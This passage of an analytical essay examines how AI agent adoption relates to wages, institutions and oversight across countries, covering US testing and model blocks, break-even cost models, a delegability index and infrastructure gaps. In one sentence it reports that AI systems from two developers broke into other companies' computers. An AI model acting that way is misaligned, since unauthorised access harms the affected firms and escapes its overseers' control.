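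CAISI has also lost some of its independence. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head after four days, and Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. *CAISI Letter* (2026), from Senator Budd's office, raised reports of the ban with two senior White House officials. By November CAISI still had no permanent leader and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The ban may not cover everything, since a NIST publication list includes an item on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August.

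New tests have not made the process much more open. In August the administration finalised voluntary tests of how well the most advanced American models can hack (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their systems had broken into other companies' computers. A month after the tests were finalised, the White House had still not released their details (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

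Even so, the United States has forced a larger change than any other country discussed here. The Commerce Department used export controls to block Mythos and Fable, and the administration delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested the blocked model days before it went offline, but Transformer's account suggests that the findings had little influence. The decision resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The government can clearly halt a leading model, but it is less clear that it would notice a less visible problem or treat two companies with the same problem alike.

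Most of this concerns models, but the risk from agents depends partly on how deployers use them. Testing whether a model can hack won't show that a shop in Ohio has given its refund agent the wrong policy. Courts, state authorities and general regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, are responsible for supervising the shop. The commission can also investigate developers, and in October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations. California and New York have passed laws on advanced AI, but these also target developers.

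Congress has been slower. One bill from the summer would give CAISI a basis in law and raise its budget to $20 million. By early December, members had also put forward three broader proposals that would each let the government block dangerous models under rules set in advance, but none of the four measures had become law.

The United States is therefore weak in rules, at least at the federal level, and has less capacity than its wealth would allow, though its capacity isn't weak by international standards. It has experts, early access to many models, working courts and agencies that can force companies to act, and most countries lack at least two of these. Power that depends on who has influence with the president arguably shouldn't count as oversight, which is a fair reason to rate the United States lower, but not to put it in the same class as a country where no official could get an agent's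 records. Its position is closer to that of the invented Northland, which adopts agents early and has decent supervisors but gives them a great deal to watch.

### Use and capacity side by side

The table below compares AI use with oversight. The percentages are Microsoft's estimates of generative AI use in the second quarter of 2026, and the Claude index is the 2025 usage index from Appel and colleagues. Both measures are only a rough guide to the use of agents.

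| | Measured AI use | Resilience pillar | Signs of practical oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 73.3% | 43.15 | No AI-specific law in early 2025, but data rules for autonomous systems in Dubai's financial centre |
| Singapore | 64.3%; Claude index 4.57 | 76.42 | Voluntary guidance on agents, a safety institute and public warnings |
| United States | 33.0%; Claude index 3.62 | 78.28 | Blocked two models; small testing centre with no power of its own |
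| France | Claude index 1.94 | 88.63 | Binding EU rules, with the high-risk duties postponed |
| India | Claude index 0.27 | 59.46 | Safety institute; withdrew its approval rule for AI tools |
| Nigeria | Claude index 0.20 | 42.66 | Fined Meta $220 million under existing law |

AI use is generally higher where oversight is stronger, but the Emirates are the exception. They have the highest use in the table and about the same resilience score as Nigeria. That score also covers how a country handles the social, economic and environmental effects of AI, so it may understate what Emirati officials could do about a faulty agent. If businesses there take up agents as quickly as people have taken up chatbots, the Emirates, a rich country, could be the first to combine mass deployment with doubtful oversight.

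## Do low wages delay agents or invite them?

The Emirates are unusual among countries with doubtful oversight because they are rich. Wages are low in most of the others, and a firm that pays its clerks $2 an hour saves much less by giving their work to an agent than a firm that pays $20. Low wages should therefore delay agents in many of the places least able to supervise them. But a firm in such a place may also avoid paying for its agent's mistakes, which would make the agent cheaper to use.

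### When an agent saves money

A deployer saves money by delegating a task if:

agent cost + (review time × wage) + (failure probability × loss the deployer bears) < task time × wage

The right side is the cost of an employee. The left side is the price of the software, plus the pay of the person who checks its work, plus the average cost of the mistakes that person misses. Mistakes count only for the losses the deployer bears, such as compensation, fines or lost business.

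Suppose an employee needs half an hour to sort out a disputed order. An agent does it for $0.50, a person spends three minutes checking the result, and 2% of the results are still wrong. These figures are invented, but the price is plausible. Latent Space put the cost of running one agent on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about $6 an hour, so $0.50 would buy five minutes.

| | Wage $20, loss $200 per failure | Wage $2, loss $200 per failure | Wage $2, loss $10 per failure |
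|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Review | $1.00 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Failures | $4.00 | $4.00 | $0.20 |
| Total with the agent | $5.50 | $4.60 | $0.80 |
| Employee alone | $10.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Saving from the agent | $4.50 | −$3.60 | $0.20 |

The agent costs a little over half as much as the employee when wages are $20 an hour, but more than four times as much when they are $2. In the last column, wages are still $2, but customers can rarely get compensation, so a failure costs the firm only $10 and the agent is cheaper than the employee.

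Weak liability can therefore reverse the decision, but the low-wage firm saves only 20 cents per dispute, while the rich-country firm saves $4.50. If connecting the agent to the firm's systems costs $10,000, the rich-country firm recovers that after about 2,200 disputes. The low-wage firm needs 50,000, so few small firms in low-wage countries would make the investment.

When liability is weak, someone other than the firm bears the other $190 of each failure. If customers bear it, they lose an average of $3.80 per task so that the firm can save 20 cents. Oversight would do the most good in this situation, but the firm has no financial reason to report it.

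Rearranging the condition gives the wage above which an agent is worth using:

break-even wage = (agent cost + failure probability × loss) ÷ (task time − review time)

In the example, the break-even wage is $10 an hour if a failure costs the firm $200, and about $1.56 if it costs $10.

The condition leaves out employees' mistakes. If the clerk also got 2% of disputes wrong, at $200 each, the clerk would cost $5.00 per task in the low-wage country, slightly more than the agent's $4.60. The failure probability should therefore measure how much more often the agent fails than a person does.

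Losses may also be smaller in poor countries simply because orders and salaries are smaller. If each failure cost the low-wage firm $20, the agent and the clerk would each cost $1.00. So a low-wage firm that uses agents isn't necessarily taking advantage of weak courts.

### What happened with earlier machines

Economists have long used similar conditions to explain why some countries automate before others. *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (Zeira, 1998) models inventions that save labour but require more capital. In this model, only countries with high productivity adopt them, and adoption widens their lead. *Machines as Engines of Growth* (Zeira, 2005) describes a feedback in which high wages encourage firms to use machines and the machines raise wages further, but which never starts in an economy that is not productive enough.

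Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, make the threshold explicit. In their model, firms automate a task when

W ÷ A > P

where W is the wage, A is how productive a worker is relative to a machine, and P is the price of renting the machine. Dividing by A matters because a low wage doesn't guarantee cheap work. If slow systems meant that the $2 clerk needed three hours per dispute, the clerk would cost $6.00 and the agent would be cheaper even with the $200 loss. The catch is that slow systems and paper records would probably hold up the agent too.

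Acemoglu and Restrepo tested the idea on ageing populations. Middle-aged and younger workers do most manual production work, so they become scarcer and more expensive as a country ages. The researchers found that ageing explains about 35% of the variation between countries in robot adoption. A ten-percentage-point increase in the ratio of workers over 56 to those aged 21 to 55 was associated with 1.6 more robots per thousand workers. The average increase in robots from 1993 to 2014 was three per thousand workers.

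Ageing had no such effect on equipment that helps workers without replacing them, such as manual machine tools and computers. If AI follows the same pattern, wages should matter more for agents than for chatbots. The usage data fit this. The American lead is about twice as large in downloads of agent tools as in Claude chats, though the downloads mostly reflect programmers.

An older argument points the other way. In *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, Acemoglu (2009) explains that in standard growth models, a larger supply of labour encourages new technology. The size of India's workforce might then attract agent developers despite low wages. Acemoglu contrasts these models with the Habakkuk hypothesis, which holds that technology advanced faster in the nineteenth-century United States than in Britain because American labour was scarce.

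Rich countries still have far more robots per manufacturing worker. The International Federation of Robotics counted 1,220 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in South Korea in 2024, 307 in the United States, 166 in China and 62 in Mexico. But China, where wages are middling, installed 54% of the world's new robots that year despite its lower density. Density also depends on what a country makes. The electronics and car industries buy the most industrial robots, and South Korea has both.

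Studies of minimum wages give better evidence of cause and effect. *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots* (Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared similar American manufacturers on either side of state borders, using data from 1992 to 2021. A 10% higher minimum wage increased robot adoption by about 8% relative to the average.

*Labor costs and the adoption of robots in China* (Fan, Hu and Tang, 2021) did much the same with neighbouring Chinese cities in different provinces. Minimum wages had a negligible effect on robot adoption from 2004 to 2007. From 2008 to 2012, a 10% increase raised a firm's probability of adopting robots by 0.11 percentage points, which is large compared with the average probability of 0.19%. One explanation is that Chinese wages were at first so far below the break-even point that a small rise made no difference. If so, low wages delay automation for a while,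 then fairly suddenly stop delaying it.

A factory has to buy a robot and rearrange its production line, whereas a shop can subscribe to an AI agent that handles refunds and leave most of the investment to the developer. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) estimates what it would cost to train AI to do visual work in American jobs, such as inspecting products. If each firm had to pay for its own system, only about 11% of the pay for such work would be worth automating, but the share rises sharply if all firms use the same service.

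With shared services, agents should therefore reach poor countries sooner than robots did. These services reduce the development cost per user, but most of the agent's cost in the example above came from its mistakes.

### How much work agents could take over

People in poor countries also do different work, much of it on farms and building sites, where software is little help. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026), published in October, presents the most detailed attempt to measure this, the Agent Delegability Index. The index estimates how much of each country's work is delegable, meaning that agents available in October 2026 could technically do it in part or in full.

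The index starts from 18,796 descriptions of tasks in an American government database of occupations. Two Claude models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, rated every task on a four-level scale:

- no meaningful role for an agent
- help at each step, with a person still producing the result
- partial delegation, in which the agent completes large parts alone but a person does an essential step or checks the work
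- full delegation, in which a person only assigns the task and accepts the result

If the models disagreed, the researchers used the lower rating. They weighted the tasks by importance and frequency to get a score for each of 433 occupations, then combined these scores with employment figures for 146 countries.

They found that 35.2% of working time worldwide goes to tasks that are at least partly delegable, but only 2.5% goes to fully delegable ones. The last column below shows the number of workers multiplied by the delegable share.

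| Countries by income | Workers in the data | At least partly delegable | Fully delegable | Delegable work, in workers' full working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 634 million | 48.7% | 3.7% | 309 million |
| Upper-middle | 615 million | 35.0% | 2.7% | 215 million |
| Lower-middle | 916 million | 28.3% | 1.8% | 259 million |
| Low | 170 million | 22.5% | 1.1% | 38 million |

On average, a country with twice another's income per head has a delegable share about five percentage points higher. Singapore has the highest share at 64.2%, compared with 51.9% in the United States, 27.8% in India and 14.7% in Burundi. But over 60% of the delegable work in the table is outside high-income countries, because most workers are. The true figure is probably higher because China seems to be missing from the data. The table counts 615 million workers in all upper-middle-income countries, and China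 alone has more than 700 million.

The main obstacle to agents in poorer countries is physical. By the models' ratings, 90.3% of agricultural work and 94.1% of elementary work, such as labouring and cleaning, consists of tasks that require someone to be present or to handle objects. Clerical work was the easiest to delegate fully, because it is mostly digital and rarely needs a licensed person's signature. In the index, all of a payroll clerk's tasks are at least partly delegable, regardless of country.

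The index's main weakness is that its task descriptions come from the United States, so it treats a payroll clerk's work as the same everywhere. A clerk who works from paper ledgers would be much harder to replace, so the index may overstate delegable work in poor countries. On the other hand, the American database has only 193 tasks for skilled farm work. Replacing the American tasks with a European list of skills shrank the difference between rich and poor countries by about a third.

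The totals also depend heavily on the rater and the instructions. The worldwide share is 35.3% using Sonnet's ratings alone and 51.4% using Haiku's. In a sample of 1,500 tasks, Sonnet rated 38% as at least partly delegable under neutral instructions and 57% when told it was a coding agent with tools. A team led by Jiménez Londoño rated 300 tasks without seeing the models' answers. Their ratings matched the models' 71% of the time, and when they differed, the team usually rated the task as more delegable. The ranking of countries is therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage.

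Before rating the tasks, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño also recorded a prediction that middle-income countries would have an adoption gap, with people using AI less than their jobs allow. The data did not support it. Across 101 countries, the delegable share of work had a correlation of 0.86 with Claude use per working-age person. With both measures on a common scale, the gap in middle-income countries was 0.06 standard deviations larger than in rich ones, which could easily be chance. In low-income countries, use was closer to the rich-country level than the delegable share was.

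This is weak evidence that wages have little effect beyond the kinds of jobs a country has. The figures count chats with Claude, and a chatbot user doesn't have to set aside $4 per task for mistakes as a deployer does. Income also affects both measures, so a correlation between them can't show how much is due to wages and how much to jobs. The result for low-income countries may be partly an artefact, because use there is close to zero and cannot fall much.

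The index leaves out prices. Its creators note that a fully delegable task may still be done by a person because the agent is too expensive relative to local wages.

### Do people build agents for well-paid work?

In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) studied the tasks for which people have prepared agents. They used skill files, which give an agent written instructions for a particular job, such as compiling a monthly sales report. GitHub had 3.8 million of these files in July 2026. The researchers excluded those that were unavailable, duplicated, unrelated to work, not in English or too short to be useful, leaving 887,568.

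They then used software that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers to measure how closely each file's description matched about 18,000 tasks in the same American database. An occupation's score is the average similarity between its tasks and all the skill files. Scores range from 0.04 for oral surgeons to 0.19 for computer programmers and average 0.11.

Better-paid occupations tend to score higher, partly because AI tools are better suited to their work. Among occupations that need similar education and are equally suited to AI, one that pays twice as much as another still scores about 0.015 higher, a modest difference. The pattern reverses for jobs that require a master's degree or more. Lee and colleagues suggest that such work may be hard to write down as instructions, or that these professionals prefer not to automate it.

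The results are consistent with the adoption condition, but they compare occupations within the United States, and wages may have a different effect across countries. A skill file also shows only that someone prepared an agent for a task. Its author may be an enthusiast who never used it for work.

Anyone can copy a public skill file. If someone in Boston writes one to save time for a $60-an-hour accountant, a firm in Dhaka can use it for free. High wages may therefore determine which agents people build first, while low-wage countries get them ready-made. Similarly, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that ageing countries developed and exported more robots and other automated machines, which spread the technology to countries that had less need to invent it.

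### Would cheaper agents make up for low wages?

If agents became free, the break-even wage in the example would fall only from $10.00 to $8.89, because the expected cost of failures would still be $4.00 per task. With a loss of $10 per failure, the wage would fall from $1.56 to $0.44. Cheaper agents therefore make the most difference in poor countries where deployers don't pay for mistakes.

Agents may not get cheaper for the firms that use them. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra costs about 60% more to run than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Gartner (2026), a research and consulting company, forecast in January that generative AI would cost more than $3 per resolved customer query by 2030, more than many offshore employees. It expects data centre costs to rise, developers to stop subsidising their prices, and queries to become more complicated. The consultancy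 Bain reports that agents already cost more than offshore staff in a few domains.

Whether AI coding costs more than a programmer depends on the country. In June, Gartner (2026) forecast that the cost of AI coding would overtake the average developer's salary by 2028. According to a reader's comment on Slashdot's *Developer AI Token Costs Could Exceed Their Salaries in Two Years* (2026), Gartner's analyst assumed a global average salary of $2,000 a month. Most American developers earn several times that, so an AI bill that exceeded an Indian developer's salary could still be small compared with a Californian developer's.

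Hindu Businessline's *India Inc. in flux* (2026) puts the average cost of AI coding at nearly triple an Indian developer's salary. Firms can't typically be paying that much, since the investor Tunguz estimates that the median company spends $137 per engineer a year on AI and the top 1% spend $89,000. The Indian figure more likely describes what heavy use would cost.

Comparisons with salaries can also mislead because they leave out how much work the agents do. A vice president at Nvidia said in Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026) that computing cost far more than the employees on the team. That may still be a bargain if the computers do ten people's work. Firms can also often use smaller, cheaper models for routine tasks, as Gartner recommends. Few shops, for example, need the most advanced model to handle refunds.

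Reliability may matter more than price. Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, built a rough model in which an agent's chance of success falls steadily as tasks get longer. An agent with a "half-life" of one hour would finish half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. If the deployer simply pays for another attempt after each failure, the basic idea implies that:

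longest task worth delegating = half-life × log₂(wage ÷ agent cost per hour of work)

Suppose the agent costs $1 for each hour of human work it attempts, as in the dispute example. With a half-life of one hour, a firm paying $20 an hour could profitably delegate tasks of up to 4.3 hours, while a firm paying $2 could delegate only tasks of up to one hour. Halving the price would raise these limits to 5.3 hours and two hours. Doubling the half-life instead would raise them to 8.6 hours and two hours.

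Stakenborg concludes that only reliability matters much. That describes the firm paying $20 well, but for the firm paying $2, halving the price helps as much as doubling the half-life. This calculation assumes that failures are harmless and easy to spot. If each failure cost the firm $200, even the low-wage firm would gain more from a reliable agent than from a cheap one.

### Where skilled people are scarce

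Specialists can be expensive even where average wages are low. In a country where clerks earn $2 an hour, a qualified accountant might earn $15 and have no free appointments for two months. For a half-hour task, with the $200 loss, the agent costs $5.25 and the accountant $7.50. The agent is cheaper even though liability is strong and most workers in the country earn low wages.

The robot studies give this some support. Acemoglu and Restrepo's results depend on the scarcity of one type of worker, and Fan and colleagues found that minimum wages had stronger effects in industries that rely on skilled labour. So agents might arrive early in accounting, programming or medical administration, even in countries where they would not be worth using for ordinary office work. But few people in poor countries have such jobs, so this might not amount to mass deployment.

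If a small business can't find an accountant at any price, its alternative to the agent is to leave the work undone. It might then accept a much higher failure rate, because a tax return with some errors could be better than none. But someone still has to check the return, and without an accountant, the three minutes of review go to someone who may not recognise a mistake.

### Cheap reviewers

Low wages also make it cheaper to review and correct agents' work, and that labor can be a large part of the cost of using them. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* advises firms to reduce the number of cases that need human attention before worrying about the model's price.

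Automatic checking cannot yet fully replace human checking. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test in which agents had to design a bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A person who looked only at the picture would have missed these flaws. The center built an AI judge to inspect such work but concluded that human judges were still necessary.

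Li and colleagues argue that teams of people and AI are often cheaper than full automation, and not just temporarily. Making an AI system good at a task is fairly cheap, but making it nearly perfect is very expensive, so firms should stop improving it once further improvement costs more than the labour it saves. Firms reach that point sooner where wages are low. Going from 90% to 99% automation of a half-hour task saves 2.7 minutes of work, worth 90 cents at $20 an hour and 9 cents at $2.

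This makes mixed teams more attractive than full automation in low-wage countries, but not necessarily more attractive than people working alone. Call centres are an obvious place for such teams. The $2 clerk costs $1.00 per dispute and the agent costs 50 cents, so the firm could save at most 50 cents per dispute, even if the agent's results were perfect and nobody reviewed them.

Cheap labour could still make agents safer where firms do use them. Suppose 6% of an agent's results would be wrong without human review and 2% would be wrong with it. If each failure costs the firm only $10, review saves an average of 40 cents per task. A three-minute review would cost $1.00 at a wage of $20 an hour, so the firm would drop it, but at $2 an hour it would cost 10 cents and the firm would keep it. Low wages can therefore preserve some human supervision even when the law gives firms little reason to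 be careful.

That supervision would cover only the mistakes that cost the firm money. A shop would tell its reviewers to look for refunds the agent shouldn't have paid. It would have much less reason to look for customers the agent wrongly turned away, unless those customers could complain to someone with the power to make the shop pay.

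## Do weak institutions hold agents back or create a need for them?

However cheap an agent is, it can't settle a disputed order from a paper ledger during a power cut, as a clerk on $2 an hour can. According to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutional quality threaten to leave developing countries behind. Institutional quality includes things a firm needs to run an agent, such as orderly records. It also includes things a government needs to check one, such as inspectors, but a shop can use an agent in a country that has none.

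### What an agent needs before it can act

The agent that handled Omar Anderson's kettle return found his account, opened the order and requested a refund to his credit card. Each step depends on something that a shop in a poor country may lack.

The model usually runs in a distant data centre, but the shop's router and computer need local electricity. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), 32% of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa lack regular electricity and 68% lack consistent internet access. Someone chatting with an AI system can ask again when the connection comes back, but an agent that loses contact with the shop's order system halfway through a return may have registered it without sending the refund, and a person then has to work out what happened.

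Sub-Saharan Africa has 18% of the world's people and 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*. The shortage of data centres matters less than the 900 million people there who are offline, because a firm deploying agents can rent computers abroad. But renting abroad can put the agents' records out of reach of local officials.

The lack of digital records is a bigger obstacle. In the World Bank's 2026 survey of firms in six developing countries, close to nine in ten used messaging apps, but only about three in ten workers used a computer every day. An agent can message customers, but it can't access an order that exists only in a notebook. Governments also name data quality and availability as their most common barrier to using AI. AI may itself reduce this obstacle. In one study that the Bank cites, generative models digitised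 large tables for about a fiftieth of the cost of outsourcing the work, and the share of tables with structural errors fell from 61.4% to 0.35%.

Software also needs digital identities, linked registries and a national payment system to confirm who a citizen is, check that they qualify for a benefit and pay it. Without these systems, it can only recommend the payment, and a civil servant has to make it. A country that lacks them could therefore have many chatbots but almost no agents. India's Aadhaar identity system and Brazil's Pix payment system show that middle-income countries can build such systems. But in the Bank's survey of 57 governments, those in lower-income countries were less likely to use them in their AI projects.

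A shop that pays a supplier to connect an agent to its order system needs some assurance that the supplier will finish the job and fix what breaks. If no court will enforce the contract, the owner may sensibly keep a human clerk instead. A monthly subscription avoids part of the risk, since the shop can stop paying. Weak courts therefore make agents harder to buy, but they also make them cheaper to run, because the shop is less likely to have to compensate customers for an agent's mistakes. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

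Finally, somebody has to install the agent and notice when it stops working. Firms in the Bank's survey gave lack of knowledge and high cost as their main reasons for not adopting AI.

Some of these gaps are easier to close than they look. For the same report, researchers had AI agents navigate government websites in 166 countries, and separately asked four language models about 20 public services in each country. A United Nations index of digital government predicted the quality of the models' answers well, but was much worse at predicting how the agents did. The agents' performance depended on how engineers had built each site. Stable links, text pages instead of scanned images, and security settings that don't block legitimate software all help, and none of them costs much. A government could therefore make its services usable by agents fairly quickly, even if it had no one who could supervise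 the agents.

### Computers and income in Europe

If these practical needs explain slow adoption, equipment should predict adoption better than income does. Henseke (2026) tested something close to this in *From Exposure to Adoption*, using a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. Overall, 12% used generative AI in their jobs. The share ranged from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg.

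Some countries have more office jobs than others, so Henseke did more than compare these rates. The study scores each occupation by how many of its tasks suit generative AI, then estimates how steeply AI use rises with that score in each country. The slope is steep if programmers use AI far more than cleaners do. In Romania and Portugal it was close to zero, because even people whose work suited AI rarely used it.

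The slope had a correlation of 0.88 with digital intensity, the share of workers who use a computer all or almost all of the time. Digital intensity alone accounts for about 77% of the variation between countries (0.88² ≈ 0.77). After Henseke controlled for digital intensity, output per worker had a correlation of only 0.04 with the slope. Workplace training was still correlated with the slope (0.49), as was the amount of analytical work in a country's jobs (0.41).

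Income still matters because it pays for computers, but the result suggests that a country need not be rich to adopt new technology early if it gives its workers computers and training. Early adoption may therefore depend more on digitisation than on wealth. That is less reassuring, because a country can digitise without building up its regulators.

I would not stretch the study much further than that.

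The European survey covers generative AI in general, was conducted when few people used agents, and includes no low-income countries. None of the six national characteristics that Henseke tested after digital intensity measured regulation or enforcement, so the study can't show whether weak oversight speeds up adoption.

World Bank surveys found that about a fifth of firms with 5 to 19 employees in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand used AI chatbots, compared with a quarter of such firms in the United States. The gap is wider for AI of any kind, which 23% of formal firms in India used, compared with 43% in the United States, and the World Bank reports an even wider gap for advanced uses. The sample leaves out firms with fewer than five workers. Nearly 90% of people in low-income and lower-middle-income countries work in firms with fewer than ten, so AI use across those economies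 is probably well below these figures.

### Small tools and stalled pilots

The World Bank advises most developing countries to start with existing AI tools and then adapt AI to local conditions. One way to adapt it is what the Bank calls small AI, meaning tools for a specific local task that work with whatever power, connection and devices people already have. The model may be small enough to run on a phone without internet, or it may be a large one that people reach by text message or voice call. Nuru, for example, runs offline on a phone and diagnosed diseased leaves better than the officers who advise farmers.

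The Bank argues for adapting AI partly because imported tools can fail in new settings. One tool for diabetic eye disease rejected more than 20% of the photographs that nurses took because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training images. In Nigeria, a tool that supports medical decisions recommended far too many laboratory tests because it was trained on data from high-income countries. Nurses notice rejected photographs immediately, but unnecessary tests look like ordinary medicine until somebody compares them with local practice, a kind of evaluation that many governments lack.

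Small AI mostly gives advice, however. Nuru identifies a crop disease, and the farmer decides what to do about it. These tools could therefore spread widely without bringing agents any closer to mass deployment. Supervisors can test a narrow tool fairly easily before its release, but they may never see what it does offline on thousands of phones.

Good tools often fail to spread. In *Closing the Adoption Gap*, a 2026 report for the American think tank New America, Kapur and Rosenberg draw on interviews, surveys and case studies from the Global South. They think the gap between what AI can do and what it actually does there matters more than advances at the frontier. They ask how to fit AI into existing workflows and social structures where resources are short, the state has limited capacity and institutions are fragile. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a similar problem, in which organisations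 keep creating pilots without getting AI into daily work.

Trust and training seem to help workers accept AI tools. FSG's *From Principles to Practice* describes a tool that workers accepted quickly because it fit into routines they already trusted and left the judgement to them. In Sierra Leone, teachers were more likely to use AI tools if they had received guidance on fitting them into their work. A business-advice tool on WhatsApp in Kenya, however, benefited only small firms that were already doing well. Workers may find agents harder to accept than these tools, since an agent takes over steps that the worker used to control.

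### When the alternative is no service

A clinic without a doctor is also a weak institution, and it has more reason to try an agent than a hospital with ten doctors. Suppose a correct answer does a patient an amount of good B, a wrong one does an amount of harm H, and the patient would otherwise get no help. Ignoring costs, the agent is worth using if its probability of being right exceeds:

minimum reliability = H ÷ (B + H)

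Where there is no doctor, if a wrong answer does half as much harm as a right answer does good, the agent does more good than harm as long as it is right more than a third of the time. If a doctor who is right 95% of the time is available, the agent has to match the doctor. But if a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, the agent must be right more than 90% of the time even where there is no doctor. So the argument is strong for maths practice and much weaker for prescribing dangerous drugs.

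Cough Against TB, which Wadhwani AI built with India's tuberculosis authorities, analyzes the sound of a person's cough to determine whether they need a test. It correctly flagged nine in ten people. If that means it finds 90 of every 100 patients, it would be poor for a hospital that tests everyone, but a village with no screening might miss most of the hundred. The ten patients it misses could still be worse off than before if a negative result stops them from seeking care.

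The World Bank describes several deployments with some evidence of results:

| Deployment | What it does | Scale and result |
|---|---|---|
| Rori, Ghana | Teaches maths by text message | Nearly a year's worth of learning from two half-hour sessions a week over eight months, at about $5 per student |
| PROMPTS, Kenya | Advises mothers through a chatbot | In a randomised trial across 40 health facilities, mothers learned more and sought care more often |
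| Eye screening, Bangladesh | Helps detect a complication of diabetes | Nearly 40% more patients screened per day |
| Court mediation, Kenya | Assigns cases to mediators | Over 10,000 cases a year and more than 1,500 mediators, with a better chance of successful mediation |

The Kenyan court algorithm comes closest to an agent, because assigning a case is an action. But it repeats one kind of prediction-based decision and doesn't work towards a goal through several steps. The other systems teach, advise or screen. Scarcity has clearly created demand for AI, but these cases don't show that it has created much demand for agents.

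Good evaluations are also rare. Only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. And some deployments replace a method that already works, so they can't be defended as better than nothing. In Bangladesh, an AI system that used mobile phone data to find poor households was less accurate than traditional ways of choosing who should receive cash.

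In *Delivering AI Impact*, the Tony Blair Institute takes the argument from scarcity further. It expects low- and middle-income countries to be well placed to lead in adoption because they have fewer old systems to replace, digitally confident populations and ambitious development goals. That is plausible for a new agency that starts with digital records, but an office with forty years of paper files also has an old system to replace.

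### Free models and familiar apps

Open-weight models remove some financial and access barriers. DeepSeek's chatbot needs no subscription or credit card, and the model's licence lets developers adapt it. Microsoft links DeepSeek's popularity in Africa, Cuba and elsewhere to restrictions on American services and limited access to foreign technology. DeepSeek use was minimal in Israel and South Korea, where other products already meet local needs. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek, but the pattern makes sense if people choose what they can get and afford.

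Messaging apps make it easier to reach customers. A chain of clinics in Nairobi could download an open-weight model without signing a contract with its developer, run it on a rented computer and connect it to the appointment book. Patients could then write to it on WhatsApp without installing a new app. Even with a free model, the clinics would still need a programmer and a digital appointment book.

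Once the clinics have downloaded the model, its developer can't correct it or cut them off if they misuse it. Microsoft observes that open systems can spread "with limited oversight". A country with few supervisors of its own therefore loses the developer's supervision too. In return, local engineers can test the model freely, but this helps only if the country has engineers with time to do it. Open models may also become harder to get, since the World Bank reports that their share of notable new models has fallen steadily since 2020.

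### Which weaknesses slow only supervision?

The Bank advises governments to set up authorisation rules, audit trails and plans for failure before they deploy agents. Using agents safely requires these measures, but a careless ministry can deploy an agent without them. Among low-income and lower-middle-income countries, 80% report having no mechanisms, or only basic ones, for evaluating how well AI performs.

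People use AI at work without waiting for official rules. In a survey of 560 judicial workers in 96 countries, 44% had used AI tools in their work but only 9% had received guidance. The tools were probably mostly chatbots rather than agents. The lack of guidance may also have made this use harder for employers to see.

| Weakness | Effect on the adoption of agents | Effect on supervision |
|---|---|---|
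| Unreliable power and internet | Slows it, especially for tasks with several steps | Makes monitoring harder |
| Paper records, no digital identity or payments | Largely limits AI to giving advice | Leaves inspectors little to examine |
| Few technical staff | Slows installation and repair | Leaves regulators short of the same people |
| Courts that rarely enforce contracts or compensation | Could slow or speed it | Weakens it |
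| No evaluators, inspectors or guidance | Has little direct effect | Weakens it |

The classification is a judgement, since no study here measures all of these effects together. The poorest countries tend to have every weakness in the table, which should keep most of them from adopting agents early. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* recommends better governance and business conditions as an affordable route to AI adoption. If that is right, general weakness in government delays the adoption of agents, and countries that have modernised unevenly are the most exposed.

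Brazil may be one of them. Its government has a low World Bank score for effectiveness, but its online platform has more than 156 million registered users and over 4,000 services, and the Pix payment system can already move money. An agent there would therefore have much of what it needs. These systems can also record what the agent does, so Brazil could build up supervision faster than a country that relies on paper records, if it hires people to examine the records and gives them the power to act on what they find.

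## Do companies take risky AI to places with lighter rules?

OpenAI released Operator, an agent that works in a web browser, in Brazil on 21 February 2025 and in the EU on 13 March, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches in Europe and more countries* (2025). Brazil has a low World Bank score for government effectiveness, but Australia, Canada, Japan and Singapore got Operator on the same day. This suggests that OpenAI was waiting to enter Europe and had no special interest in Brazil's weak oversight.

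### Moving away, holding back and serving from abroad

"Regulatory arbitrage" can mean several things, with different effects. A company can move its headquarters or engineers to a country with lighter rules, which is slow and expensive. It can also stay where it is and launch a product late, or never, in a strict market, which loses it sales but doesn't bring the product anywhere new. Or it can run an activity in one country that affects people in another, like the call-centre company in Manila that handles German returns, though that company is probably there for the lower wages rather than lighter rules.

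Software makes it cheap to serve people from abroad. A factory owner who wants laxer rules has to build a new plant and ship the goods back, but a company that uses AI agents to handle refunds can rent computers in another country within minutes, and its customers may never notice.

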